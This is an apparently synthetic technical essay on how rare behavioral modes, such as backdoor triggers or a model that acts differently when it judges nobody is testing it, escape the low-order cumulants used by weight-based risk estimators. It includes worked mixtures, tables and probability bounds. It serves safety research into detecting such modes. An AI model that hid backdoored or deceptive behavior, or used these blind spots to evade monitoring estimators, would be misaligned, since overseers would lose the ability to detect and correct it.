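# Rare behavioral modes and the low-order cumulants of model outputs: which statistics reveal them

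## Rare modes, cumulants and the estimators that track them

A machine learning model can behave well on nearly every input and still behave catastrophically on a very small share. Developers mostly judge models by sampling, which means running them on many inputs and examining the outputs. If the bad behavior occurs once in a billion runs, a test of a few million runs will very probably miss it. Some researchers have therefore tried to estimate the probability of such behavior from the model's weights, by working out the distribution of its internal activations without running it on any particular input. Their estimators summarize each distribution with a limited set of statistics, typically means, variances and perhaps some higher-order terms. These statistics can describe typical behavior accurately but barely change when a very rare behavior appears.

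### The engineering assistant

The usual example comes from *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI alignment. A powerful AI engineering assistant, M, takes a project description x and suggests an action M(x). Its users want help with their projects, but they never want it to suggest something like building a doomsday device. A behavior counts as catastrophic here if it must never occur in the real world. This includes destroying all life on Earth but not a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian. A catastrophe detector C returns 1 if an output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The goal is to estimate P(C(M(x)) = 1) for a random x drawn from a distribution D of project descriptions.

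The center does not yet know how to build a good detector. Its default plan is to have a weaker, trusted AI system examine each proposed action, with more time to think and the freedom to run experiments. The center concedes that a much smarter M might propose a catastrophe that the weaker system could not recognize. The estimation problem assumes that such a detector, C, already exists, that running it on every output in deployment takes too many resources, and that nobody has found an input on which it returns 1.

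The obvious way to estimate the probability of a rare behavior is Monte Carlo sampling, running the assistant on random inputs and averaging the detector's verdicts. Wu and Hilton call the general task low probability estimation in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They point out that when the true probability is well below 1/n, the average over n runs is almost always exactly 0, whether the truth is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) notes that sampling a behavior of probability p may take on the order of 1/p runs. *Low Probability Estimation*, an essay by a former ARC researcher, gives the example of a tester who sees no catastrophe in 10,000 runs and cannot tell a risk of 1 in 100,000 from a risk of 1 in a trillion.

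A red team's deliberate search for bad inputs helps only if it finds at least one. The Alignment Research Center proposes treating the red team as a process that generates inputs and asking how likely that process is to produce a catastrophic one. That probability may be small but nonzero.

### Why a tiny probability matters

Part of the reason is scale. If the assistant fails once in a million uses, a test of 10,000 inputs will find no failures about 99% of the time. Ten million uses in deployment will produce ten failures on average, and the chance of at least one exceeds 99.99%. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes low-probability events under large-scale use as "eventual certainties".

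A probability also holds only for the input distribution it is defined over. Inputs that were extremely rare in training can become common later, and Wu and Hilton mention jailbreaks, where somebody picks inputs because they produce bad outputs. We may learn very little from a rate of 10⁻⁹ under D about the rate under an attacker's distribution, except that the behavior exists and somebody could find it.

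The hardest case is a model that behaves differently when it judges that nobody is testing it. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, imagines a model that checks on every input whether the year is 2032 yet, behaving exactly as its developers want until it is and then doing something completely different. Testers could change the dates on the news articles they feed it, but a capable model may notice that other details do not fit. Hilton suggests randomizing those details, such as the president's name, until a tiny fraction of the articles would convince the model. The Alignment Research Center adds that the estimate need not be precise. Catastrophic actions are complex, so a benign system would almost never take one by accident, whereas a deceptive system that occasionally misjudges its situation would take one deliberately. Telling the two systems apart requires only detecting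 that there are conditions under which the system would act this way.

*Low Probability Estimation* raises the serious objection that a model could enter a rare mode only when its input contains the prime factorization of RSA-2048, a published number that nobody has been able to factor. Any distribution that testers can write down gives the correct factors an astronomically small probability, so even an exact estimate of p would be too small to distinguish from noise. This objection concerns the choice of D and applies to every estimator, whatever statistics it keeps. It does not apply to the many cases in which the trigger has appreciable probability under a distribution that testers can construct.

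### Rare modes as components of a mixture

Let X be a single number from one run of the model, such as a logit (the raw score that a language model gives a candidate token) or the size of an activation along some direction. If the model has a rare way of behaving, the distribution of X is a mixture:

distribution of X = (1 − p) · bulk + p · mode

The rare mode is the component in which the model behaves differently, and the bulk is everything else. The mode weight p is the probability that an output belongs to the rare mode. The probability of catastrophe can be lower than p, since not every output in the mode need be catastrophic. The displacement Δ is the distance from the bulk's center to the mode's center along a chosen direction, measured in standard deviations of the bulk along that direction. A mode with a large displacement along one axis of activation space may have zero displacement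 along most others.

A behavior can be rare because few inputs trigger it or because the model seldom samples it. A backdoor is an example of the first kind, where the model behaves normally unless the input contains a particular phrase or date. The second kind arises because a language model usually samples each token from its own probabilities, so one prompt can lead to many chains of reasoning, and a very small share of those may end in harmful behavior. Hilton observes that the sampling randomness can be treated as extra random bits alongside the input, which makes the two cases formally the same. They still differ for a tester, who doesn't know which prompt triggers a backdoor but may already have the prompt that can produce a rare reasoning path and can run it again.

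### Moments and cumulants

The k-th moment of X is the average of its k-th power, m_k = E[Xᵏ]. Cumulants rearrange the same information so that each order contains only what the lower orders leave unexplained. The first four are:

- κ₁ = m₁
- κ₂ = m₂ − m₁²
- κ₃ = m₃ − 3m₂m₁ + 2m₁³
- κ₄ = m₄ − 4m₃m₁ − 3m₂² + 12m₂m₁² − 6m₁⁴

The first cumulant of a random variable is its mean and the second is its variance. For a variable with mean 0 and variance 1, the third is E[X³], which measures lopsidedness, and the fourth is E[X⁴] − 3, which is large when the distribution has heavy tails.

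Cumulants can also be defined jointly for several variables. The second-order joint cumulant is the covariance, κ(X, Y) = E[XY] − E[X]E[Y]. In general, the average of a product is a sum over all the ways of splitting its factors into groups, where each term is the product of the groups' joint cumulants. For three variables with mean 0, every term is zero except the one that keeps all three in a single group, so κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ].

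Every cumulant of a Gaussian above the second is zero. Cumulants are defined by expanding the logarithm of E[exp(tX)] in powers of t, where the coefficient of tᵏ is κ_k/k!. For a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², that logarithm is exactly μt + σ²t²/2, so the series stops at t². Cumulants of third order and higher therefore measure departures from a Gaussian. But a distribution whose third and fourth cumulants are both zero need not be Gaussian, because the departure may first appear at the fifth or sixth order.

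### The presumption of independence

An estimator that works from a network's weights has to combine many facts about the network, usually without knowing how they all relate. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) suggests estimating E[XY] as E[X]E[Y] when nothing suggests that X and Y are related, and revising the estimate if a relation is found. The paper's main example is twin primes. A random integer x up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so the default estimate of the chance that x and x + 2 are both prime is 1/ln²N. All the known corrections together raise this estimate by only about 30%. The default fails completely for x and x + 1, since one of them is always even.

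The presumption of independence is powerful but risky when used to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* considers a detector that returns 1 only if three independent conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. Multiplying these probabilities gives 10⁻¹⁸, an estimate that takes roughly three million samples, whereas direct sampling would need about 10¹⁸. But *Low Probability Estimation* describes a model that misbehaves when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind all at once, with each property occurring in two of every 10,000 prompts. Assuming independence gives a probability of 8 × 10⁻¹². If the three properties always occur together, the probability is 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is 25 million times larger. That correlation comes from the prompts people write and may not be reflected in the model's weights at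 all.

Cumulants extend the presumption of independence to more than two variables. If one group of variables is independent of the rest, every joint cumulant that mixes the two groups is zero. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose zero as the default for any cumulant that is not available to the estimator. When only means and covariances are available, this amounts to treating the variables as jointly Gaussian.

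### Cumulant propagation

Cumulant propagation estimates the cumulants of each layer's activations from those of the previous layer, using the weights instead of sampled inputs. Christiano and colleagues introduced it for arithmetic circuits. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) developed it for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. MLPs are networks that alternate between multiplying by a weight matrix and applying a simple nonlinear function to each coordinate. In wide MLPs with random weights, cumulant propagation can be more accurate than sampling with the same amount of compute.

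1. Choose a maximum order K and start from a Gaussian input with independent coordinates of mean 0 and variance 1. Every variance is then 1, and all other cumulants are 0.
2. Pass through the weight matrix W. Cumulants are linear in each argument, so the covariance of outputs a and b is the sum over i and j of W_ai W_bj κ(X_i, X_j). A third-order cumulant takes three copies of W in the same way. This step adds no error of its own.
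3. Pass through the nonlinearity, using a Hermite expansion to turn the cumulants of its inputs into those of its outputs.
4. Truncate: set every cumulant above order K to zero.
5. Repeat for each layer and read off the mean of the final output. If the detector forms the last part of the network, that mean is the estimated probability of catastrophe.

Higher cumulants begin to affect the mean at the Hermite step. The Hermite polynomials (1, z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z, z⁴ − 6z² + 3 and so on) all average to zero under a standard Gaussian, except the first. The nonlinearity φ can be written as a sum of terms c_k He_k(z)/k!, where c_k is the average of φ(Y)He_k(Y) over a standard Gaussian Y. For an input Z with mean 0 and variance 1 that is not quite Gaussian, the cubic polynomial averages to κ₃ and the quartic one to κ₄, so the mean of φ(Z) begins c₀ + c₃κ₃/6 + c₄κ₄/24. ReLU, which replaces negative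 values with zero, has c₀ ≈ 0.399, c₃ = 0 and c₄ ≈ −0.399, so a fourth cumulant of 1 lowers the mean activation by about 0.017, a correction that an estimator with K = 3 omits.

The method truncates higher-order cumulants because they have too many entries to track. A layer of width 256 has 256 means and 65,536 entries in its covariance matrix, but almost 17 million third-order entries and over 4 billion fourth-order ones. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes the method as alternating between a deduction step, which performs one piece of the computation exactly, and a projection step, which simplifies the result to keep its size manageable.

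Estimates for later layers cannot use any information that the projection drops. The Alignment Research Center gives a simple example for layer-by-layer estimates in general. The first layer outputs x and h(x), where h is a random-looking function that equals 1 half the time. The second layer computes h(x) again and checks whether the two values agree, which they always do. An estimator that cannot represent the dependence between x and h(x) treats the two values as independent coin flips and puts the probability of agreement at 0.5.

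### Which statistics would change?

A rare mode can influence the final estimate only through the statistics that the estimator keeps and updates. Anyone relying on the estimator therefore needs to know which of these statistics would change noticeably if a rare mode were present. If the means and covariances are nearly the same with and without the mode, a reassuring estimate based on them is no evidence that the mode is absent, however accurately they are computed.

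The mixture argument is elementary probability, and publications from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) make a few related points. ARC discusses a method that learns features of the activations, and remarks that a "lethality" feature might be informative about catastrophe but almost useless for modeling typical inputs. Because the learning objective is an average over inputs, it may do little to make the method represent such a feature. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says that its algorithm tracks the lowest-order deviations from a Gaussian, and that specific higher-order deviations can become much more important in trained networks. ARC also does not expect cumulant propagation to work for a network with worst-case weights in its second layer, because the largest cumulants need not be the low-order ones. These last two remarks concern higher-order structure of any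 kind, and a rare mode is one possible source of it.

The closest published mixture has exactly the form of a bulk with a rare mode, though Christiano and colleagues constructed it for a different purpose. They take a variable with variance 1 and a fourth cumulant of 100, and ask what to presume about the sixth. It cannot be zero, because the average of (100X − X³)² would then be negative. Their alternative is a mixture that is almost entirely Gaussian, with a small weight ε on a single point at a distance proportional to ε^(−1/4). As ε shrinks, the point's contribution to the variance falls like ε^(1/2), its contribution to the fourth moment stays constant, and its contribution to the sixth grows without limit, like ε^(−1/2). The mixture's entropy, a measure of its unpredictability, approaches that of a plain Gaussian. They use the example to show that no maximum-entropy distribution fits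 the given cumulants.

Choosing a statistic also involves more than choosing its order. Neyman (2023), in *Heuristic Arguments*, warns that simple outlier detection gives every direction in activation space equal importance, although some directions affect the model's behavior far more than others. The informative feature may also not be a direction, as in his example of the product of three activations. If each of the three has mean 0, the average of that product is their joint third-order cumulant, and it can change while every mean and covariance stays the same.

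## Calculating how far a rare mode moves each cumulant

To find out whether the tracked cumulants would reveal a rare mode, we can compare their values for the whole distribution with their values for the bulk alone. In the simplest case, the difference depends only on the mode weight p, the displacement Δ and the order of the cumulant. At the low orders that estimators usually track, this difference is often smaller than the estimator's error.

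### A mode that is a displaced copy of the bulk

Suppose the mode has the same shape as the bulk and differs only in position. Choose units in which the bulk has standard deviation 1. Let Z be a draw from the bulk, and let B be a Bernoulli variable, which equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of Z. Then

X = Z + ΔB

X is an ordinary output when B is 0 and an ordinary output shifted by Δ when B is 1. Agostini, Améndola and Ranestad (2019), in *Moment Identifiability of Homoscedastic Gaussian Mixtures*, write mixtures of Gaussians with a common covariance matrix in this form. They note that their approach also applies to other families of distributions with a location parameter, so the bulk need not be Gaussian.

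The cumulants of independent variables add, and multiplying a variable by Δ multiplies its k-th cumulant by Δᵏ. Therefore

κ_k(X) = κ_k(Z) + Δᵏ κ_k(B)

The last term is the shift that the rare mode causes. To evaluate it we need the cumulants of B. The first is p, and a well-known recursion supplies the others: differentiate the previous cumulant with respect to p, then multiply by p(1 − p). The next three are

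- κ₂(B) = p(1 − p)
- κ₃(B) = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)
- κ₄(B) = p(1 − p)(1 − 6p + 6p²)

All of these are close to p when p is small, so the k-th cumulant moves by approximately pΔᵏ.

The approximation becomes inaccurate at high orders. *Almost Sure Local Limit Theorem for the Dickman distribution* (2013) gives an explicit formula for Bernoulli cumulants, in which the leading correction to p is −(2ᵏ⁻¹ − 1)p². With p = 10⁻⁶, the approximation is accurate to within 1% up to order 14, but at order 20 it is about twice the true value. A cruder bound is available for larger p. *Learning Exponential Families in High-Dimensions* (2009) proves that, for k ≥ 3, the absolute value of the k-th cumulant of B is at most (k − 1)! times the variance of B.

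If Δ is greater than 1, the shift grows by a factor of Δ with each order. It reaches size 1 when pΔᵏ = 1, which happens at order

k = ln(1/p) / ln Δ

This table gives that order for several mode weights and displacements.

| Mode weight p | Δ = 5 | Δ = 10 | Δ = 30 | Δ = 100 | Δ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 4.3 | 3 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 8.6 | 6 | 4.1 | 3 | 2 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 12.9 | 9 | 6.1 | 4.5 | 3 |
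| 10⁻¹² | 17.2 | 12 | 8.1 | 6 | 4 |

Wu and colleagues ran cumulant propagation with maximum orders from 1 to 4. A mode of weight 10⁻⁶ at ten standard deviations would need order 6, and the full sixth-order tensor for a layer of width 256 has about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries. If Δ is below 1, the shift gets smaller with each order and never reaches 1 in the range where the approximation holds. If Δ is zero in some direction, a displaced copy of the bulk changes no cumulant in that direction.

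A shift of size 1 is only a convenient benchmark, and it is too easy to meet when the bulk is far from Gaussian. An exponential distribution with variance 1 has a k-th cumulant of (k − 1)!, which is 120 at order six. Against that bulk, a mode with p = 10⁻⁶ and Δ = 10 adds at most 3% to the existing cumulant at any order. The effect is small because the exponential distribution already has a probability of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ of landing more than ten standard deviations above its mean, which is 17 times the weight of the mode.

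### A mode with its own variance

A real rare mode is unlikely to have the same spread as the bulk. A backdoor might produce almost the same output every time, while a rare reasoning path might lead to many different outputs. When the spreads differ, X is no longer a sum of two independent parts, but we can still average over the two components separately. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026), a paper on privacy auditing, derives the cumulants of a two-component Gaussian mixture this way.

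Let the bulk be N(0, 1), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the mode be N(Δ, s²). Then

E[exp(tX)] = (1 − p) exp(t²/2) + p exp(Δt + s²t²/2)

Taking the logarithm and subtracting the bulk's own term, t²/2, leaves

log(1 + p[exp(Δt + vt²/2) − 1]), where v = s² − 1

For small p this is approximately p[exp(Δt + vt²/2) − 1]. The shift in the k-th cumulant is p times the coefficient of tᵏ/k! in that exponential:

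- order 1: pΔ
- order 2: p(Δ² + v)
- order 3: p(Δ³ + 3Δv)
- order 4: p(Δ⁴ + 6Δ²v + 3v²)

If the mode is as wide as the bulk, v is zero and the formula reduces to pΔᵏ. With p = 10⁻⁶ and Δ = 10, making the mode three times as wide as the bulk raises the shift in the variance only from 1.00 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.08 × 10⁻⁴, but it raises the shift in the fourth cumulant from 0.010 to 0.015 and the shift in the sixth from 1 to 2.5. Shrinking the mode from the bulk's width to a single point lowers the shift in the sixth cumulant from 1 to 0.85. So when a mode lies far from the bulk, its width has little effect on the shift in the variance and a moderate effect on the shifts in higher cumulants.

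### A mode of weight one in a million

Suppose the bulk is N(0, 1), the mode is N(10, 1), p = 10⁻⁶, and an output counts as catastrophic when X > 7. Nearly all of the mode lies above this threshold and the bulk almost never reaches it, so the true probability of a catastrophic output is 0.9987 × 10⁻⁶.

The Gaussian estimate uses only the mean, 10⁻⁵, and the variance, 1.0001. A Gaussian with these values exceeds 7 with probability 1.3 × 10⁻¹², which is too small by a factor of almost 800,000 even though the mean and variance are correct. The Alignment Research Center points out that matching the mean and covariance gives the closest Gaussian in Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The divergence here is only about 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), so by this measure the Gaussian fits the mixture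 very well.

Higher cumulants can improve the estimate through the same Hermite expansion that cumulant propagation uses, except that a function returning 1 above the threshold and 0 below it replaces the nonlinearity. For each order, the table shows the shift in the cumulant and the estimate when all cumulants up to that order are exact and the rest keep their Gaussian values.

| Highest order used | Shift in that cumulant | Estimate of P(X > 7) |
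|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² |
| 2 | 10⁻⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² |
| 3 | 10⁻³ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹² |
| 4 | 10⁻² | 2.6 × 10⁻¹² |
| 5 | 0.1 | 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 6 | 1 | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Even with six exact cumulants, the estimate is about 5,000 times too small. It hardly changes when the sixth cumulant moves by a full unit because each correction is multiplied by the Gaussian density at the threshold, which at 7 is only 9.1 × 10⁻¹². The sixth-order correction is this density times 13,482 (the fifth Hermite polynomial at 7) times κ₆/720, which gives 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The sixth cumulant would have to be nearly 6,000 for this term alone to account for the missing probability.

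A cumulant can therefore reveal the mode without giving a good estimate of its probability. An engineer who knew the bulk was Gaussian and found a sixth cumulant of 1 would have good reason to investigate. But an automatic procedure that put the same number into the expansion would still estimate the risk as negligible.

Estimating the low-order statistics from samples doesn't reduce the number of samples needed to detect the mode either. The standard error of a variance estimated from N Gaussian samples is about √(2/N), so reducing it to 10⁻⁴, the size of the shift, takes 200 million samples, about 200 of which would come from the mode itself.

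### Could exact cumulants identify the mode?

One objection is that the third and fourth cumulants seem to identify the mode completely, because their shifts are small but nonzero and an estimator that works from the model's weights has no sampling noise. In the example, the fourth cumulant divided by the third is 10, which is the displacement, and the third cumulant divided by 10³ is 10⁻⁶, which is the mode weight.

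This is the method of moments, which Karl Pearson proposed along with Gaussian mixtures to model subpopulations of crabs. Agostini and colleagues give a closed-form solution that recovers a mixture of two Gaussians with equal covariance from its moments up to order four. Moments up to order three aren't enough. In our one-dimensional example, a third cumulant of 10⁻³ fits a mode of weight 10⁻⁶ at ten standard deviations and one of weight 10⁻⁹ at a hundred equally well.

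The objection is correct if the bulk is exactly Gaussian and the estimator's errors are much smaller than the shifts. Neither condition is likely to hold in a neural network. Wu and colleagues prove that, in random networks of width n with polynomial activation functions, the fourth cumulant of a single neuron's preactivation has a mean square of at most order 1/n², so its typical size is at most of order 1/n. At width 256, 1/n is about 0.004, although the theorem does not specify the constant factor. A shift of 0.01 could easily be of the same order as a network's departures from a Gaussian without any rare mode. These departures may be larger in trained networks.

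*Let's Ask Gauss* notes that the complete sequence of cumulants uniquely determines the distribution of such a mixture, so the rare mode must affect at least one of them. The mode is hidden because we compute only the first few cumulants and are uncertain about the bulk.

### Twenty features and one trigger

In a multivariable example from the Alignment Research Center, a catastrophe detector represents each proposed action as a point in a latent space (an internal numerical representation) and flags the action if it is too large in twenty specific directions at once. For each direction, researchers identify a feature of the model that would make the action large in that direction and that is active with probability 1/100. If the features are independent, the probability that all twenty are active is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰.

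Now suppose the model also has a backdoor. A trigger with probability 10⁻⁶ switches on all twenty features, which otherwise remain independent. The probability of catastrophe rises from 10⁻⁴⁰ to about 10⁻⁶.

The trigger barely changes the first two orders of cumulants. The mean of each feature rises from 0.01 to 0.010001. The trigger raises each feature's probability of being active by 0.99, so the covariance between any two features is 10⁻⁶ × 0.99², or 9.8 × 10⁻⁷. Dividing this by each feature's variance of 0.0099 gives a correlation of about 10⁻⁴. Wu and colleagues report that the covariance between two different neurons in their random networks is typically of order 1/√n, which is about 0.06 at width 256. An extra correlation of 10⁻⁴ would be very hard to notice among values of that size.

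Suppose an estimator is given every exact mean and covariance and sets all higher joint cumulants to zero. It calculates the average product of the twenty features as a sum with one term for each way of splitting them into singles and pairs. There are 190 ways to choose one pair, 14,535 ways to choose two separate pairs, and so on. The sum is about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁰, which is five times the estimate that assumes independence. The true value is 10³⁴ times that estimate, and the missing probability comes from joint cumulants of orders three to twenty.

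The trigger's effect depends strongly on the direction chosen. The trigger displaces any single feature by 0.99/0.0995, or about ten standard deviations, much as in the one-dimensional example. It displaces the sum of all twenty features by 44.5 standard deviations, because it moves every feature the same way while their ordinary fluctuations partly cancel. The variance of the sum still rises by only 0.2%. But its fourth cumulant, in units where the sum has variance 1, rises from about 4.8 to 8.7.

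Adding features together helps only because they share a trigger. If each feature had a separate, independent trigger of probability 10⁻⁶, the fourth cumulant of the sum would rise by only about 0.0004. An estimator would therefore have to track the right combination of features and compare its fourth cumulant with a normal value of 4.8, established in advance. Statistics that condition on part of the trigger, or give large values more weight, may make the change easier to see.

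### Large displacements and Tukey's contaminated normal

Statistics courses often teach a seemingly opposite lesson, that a few outliers can badly distort a variance. The classic source is John Tukey's 1960 paper on a "contaminated" normal distribution. He took most observations from N(0, 1) and a small fraction ε from N(0, 9), which has the same center and three times the standard deviation.

For purely Gaussian data, the standard deviation measures spread more efficiently than the mean absolute deviation (the average distance from the center). Tukey found that very slight contamination from a wider distribution reverses this. Kafadar (2003), in *John Tukey and Robustness*, gives the crossover as ε = 0.0018, or on average about two observations in a thousand from the wider distribution, using Peter Huber's correction to Tukey's figure of 0.018. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions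 to Robust Statistics*, quotes Tukey's warning that "indetectable or barely detectable non-normality" may have large effects.

In Tukey's distribution, the rare mode has no displacement but has its own variance, so the earlier formula applies with Δ = 0 and v = 8. It predicts a shift of 8ε in the variance and 192ε in the fourth cumulant. *On the efficiency of Gini's mean difference* (Gerstenberger and Vogel, 2014) lists the distribution's exact moments, which give a variance of 1 + 8ε and a fourth cumulant of 192ε(1 − ε), matching the prediction to first order in ε.

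At Tukey's crossover, the variance has risen by only 1.4%, while the fourth cumulant has reached about 0.35. The standard deviation loses its advantage because the fourth moment governs how much the sample variance fluctuates between samples. Tukey's result is therefore mainly about the reliability of an estimate from data, and it does not imply that the true variance moves very much. SAS's *The contaminated normal distribution* (2016), citing Tukey, notes that ε has to be 0.1 for the two components to contribute equally to the variance. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the variance would move by 0.000008 and the fourth cumulant by 0.0002.

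More distant outliers raise the variance more. Kafadar describes a later test case, the "one-wild situation", in which one observation in the sample comes from N(0, 100) and the rest come from N(0, 1). In a sample of twenty, that observation raises the average variance from 1 to almost 6. With a weight of 10⁻⁶ instead of 1/20, the same wide component would raise the variance by only 0.0001.

How much a rare mode changes the variance therefore depends on the size of p(Δ² + v). With p = 10⁻⁶ and a mode as wide as the bulk, a displacement of 100 standard deviations adds 1% to the variance, and a displacement of 1,000 doubles it. The claim that low-order cumulants miss rare modes is false for displacements of this size. For the same reason, a known variance limits how much probability can lie very far from the mean.

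Layer normalization, used in many language models, limits how far activations can move by rescaling each activation vector to a fixed length. If we ignore the learned scaling that usually follows, a normalized vector of width 4,096 has length 64, so two such vectors can differ by at most 128 along any direction. Where the bulk has a standard deviation of 1, a mode of weight 10⁻⁶ can therefore add at most about 1.6% to the variance. It reaches that maximum only if the mode and the bulk's center lie at opposite extremes. Activations between normalization layers can be larger, so this limit does not apply everywhere in the network.

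### Directions in which the bulk hardly varies

Because Δ is measured in standard deviations of the bulk, a small raw movement can produce a very large Δ. Suppose the bulk has a standard deviation of 0.0001 along some direction and the mode lies 0.1 away. Then Δ is 1,000, and a mode of weight 10⁻⁶ doubles the variance in that direction. Normalization does not prevent this, because it limits only the raw movement.

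The extreme case is a neuron that outputs 0 on every ordinary input and 1 when a trigger is present. The bulk has no variance, so the displacement is infinite and all of the neuron's variance comes from the rare mode. A backdoored network might well contain a neuron close to this, because it has to recognize its trigger somehow. This is probably the most serious exception to the argument, because detecting the rare mode requires neither an enormous activation nor a high-order cumulant.

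Low-order cumulants can reveal a rare mode in a quiet direction, provided that their estimation errors are small compared with the bulk's variance in that direction. In the first example, the raw variance doubles from 1 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁸, but an estimator whose covariances are off by 10⁻⁶ would not detect the change. The estimator must also examine this direction separately, since an average over all the neurons in a layer would hide the change.

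### The detector's 0/1 output

The catastrophe detector's 0/1 output is itself a quiet direction, and its mean is exactly the probability of catastrophe. An estimator that gets this mean right therefore needs no higher cumulants of the output. This may seem to conflict with the claim that low-order cumulants miss the rare mode.

This mean is hard to estimate because the estimator has to calculate it from the statistics of earlier layers. In the one-dimensional example, an estimator that describes X only by its exact mean and variance obtains 1.3 × 10⁻¹² for the mean of the output, because truncating the distribution of X to these two statistics removed the mode.

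Wu and colleagues saw the effect of truncation in their random networks. They replaced the last nonlinearity with a function that returns 1 when its input exceeds 3, so the average output was a small probability. One of their baselines estimated the mean and variance of each input to this function by sampling, then calculated the probability as if the input were Gaussian. It performed about as well as a method that got the mean and variance from cumulant propagation. They concluded that most of the error came from ignoring the third and higher cumulants of those inputs.

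Absolute error is also a poor measure of accuracy for rare catastrophes. Wu and colleagues' main theorem gives a mean squared error of order 1/nᴷ for networks with random weights and polynomial activations, where n is the width and K is the maximum order. With width 256 and K = 3, the typical error is about 0.0002, ignoring the constant factor. That may be excellent for an ordinary average output, but it is about 240 times larger than a probability of 10⁻⁶. An estimator that always returned zero would have an absolute error of only 10⁻⁶, yet it would never detect anything. Relative error is therefore the useful measure, since it is 100% for an estimate of zero. Wu and colleagues included the zero estimate as a baseline because it beats ordinary sampling once the probability falls below one over the number of samples.

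The measured results were much better than the absolute guarantee might suggest. With K = 3, cumulant propagation used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. Its relative error stayed below 30% for probabilities of roughly 2 × 10⁻⁶, a hundred times lower than 1/5,695. It beat every baseline until probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/5,695, although at sufficiently small probabilities no method did much better than estimating zero.

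These results show that three orders of cumulants can be enough to estimate an event as rare as the one in our example. However, the networks had random weights, with no separate mode trained or planted in them. Their rare event was probably in the far tail of a nearly Gaussian distribution, where the Gaussian density gives roughly the right scale and a third cumulant corrects it. In our example, the Gaussian density at the threshold is almost unrelated to the true probability, which depends on how often the model enters the mode.

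## Working out what the tracked cumulants can exclude

We can also work backwards from the values of the tracked cumulants, by finding the largest weight a mode could have in any distribution with those values. If one of these distributions has a mode of weight 10⁻⁶, the cumulants alone cannot rule that mode out, even if they are known exactly.

### Mean and variance

Let X have mean 0 and variance 1, and let x be a positive number. The quantity (1 + xX)²/(1 + x²)² is never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever X ≥ x. Its average is therefore at least P(X ≥ x). Since E[X] = 0 and E[X²] = 1, the average of the numerator is 1 + x², so

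P(X ≥ x) ≤ 1/(1 + x²)

This is Cantelli's inequality. Nobody can improve it without more information, because the following distribution attains it. If X equals x with probability 1/(1 + x²) and −1/x otherwise, then X has mean 0 and variance 1, and it reaches x with probability equal to the bound.

At ten standard deviations the bound is 1/101. An exact mean and variance are thus compatible with a mode almost 10,000 times heavier than the one-in-a-million mode of the running example. The variance alone excludes a weight of 10⁻⁶ only from about 1,000 standard deviations outward. (Here x counts standard deviations of the whole distribution, whereas Δ counts those of the bulk. The two nearly agree when pΔ² is small, but in the two-point distribution the bulk has no variance at all.)

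If X can take any real value, knowing the third cumulant exactly adds nothing to what the mean and variance exclude. A tiny probability mass placed very far away can supply any required third moment while barely changing the variance, so the two-point distribution needs only a negligible correction to match. The output of cumulant propagation with a maximum order of 3 therefore excludes no more, strictly speaking, than its means and variances do.

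The third moment does help when X cannot be negative, as with the output of a ReLU. *Optimal Inequalities in Probability Theory* (Bertsimas and Popescu, 1999) gives the best possible bound for that case in closed form. If the input to the ReLU is a standard Gaussian, the mean and variance of the output limit the probability of reaching 10 to 0.0037, and adding the third moment lowers this limit to 0.00022.

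### Higher moments

Cantelli's argument extends to any even number of moments. Choose a polynomial q of degree at most m that equals 1 at x and is at least 1 in absolute value everywhere beyond x. Then P(X ≥ x) ≤ E[q(X)²], and the right-hand side depends only on the first 2m moments. To find the best q, write it as a sum of a_j π_j, where the π_j are the orthonormal polynomials of the distribution: the average of π_i π_j is 0 when i and j differ, and the average of π_j² is 1. The quantity to minimize is then the sum of the a_j², subject to q(x) = 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the minimum is

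1 / (π₀(x)² + π₁(x)² + … + π_m(x)²)

Mathematicians call this the Christoffel function. It is the greatest mass that any distribution with the given 2m moments can have at the point x. If x lies beyond the largest root of π_m, the function is also the greatest mass at or beyond x. The result belongs to a family named after Chebyshev, Markov and Stieltjes. According to Bertsimas and Popescu, Chebyshev posed the problem in 1874 without a proof, and his student Markov solved it ten years later.

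For Gaussian moments, π_j is the Hermite polynomial He_j divided by √j!, so the bound is 1/(Σ He_j(x)²/j!), where j runs from 0 to m. For m up to 5, all roots of these polynomials lie below 3. The table gives the limits at 7, the catastrophe threshold of the running example, and at 10, the center of its mode. The last column shows how far out a mode of weight 10⁻⁶ could lie.

| Gaussian moments matched | Greatest mass at or beyond 7 | Greatest mass at or beyond 10 | Farthest position of a 10⁻⁶ mode |
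|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 × 10⁻² | 9.9 × 10⁻³ | 1,000 |
| 4 | 8.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 37.6 |
| 6 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 13.5 |
| 8 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.5 |
| 10 | 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.7 |

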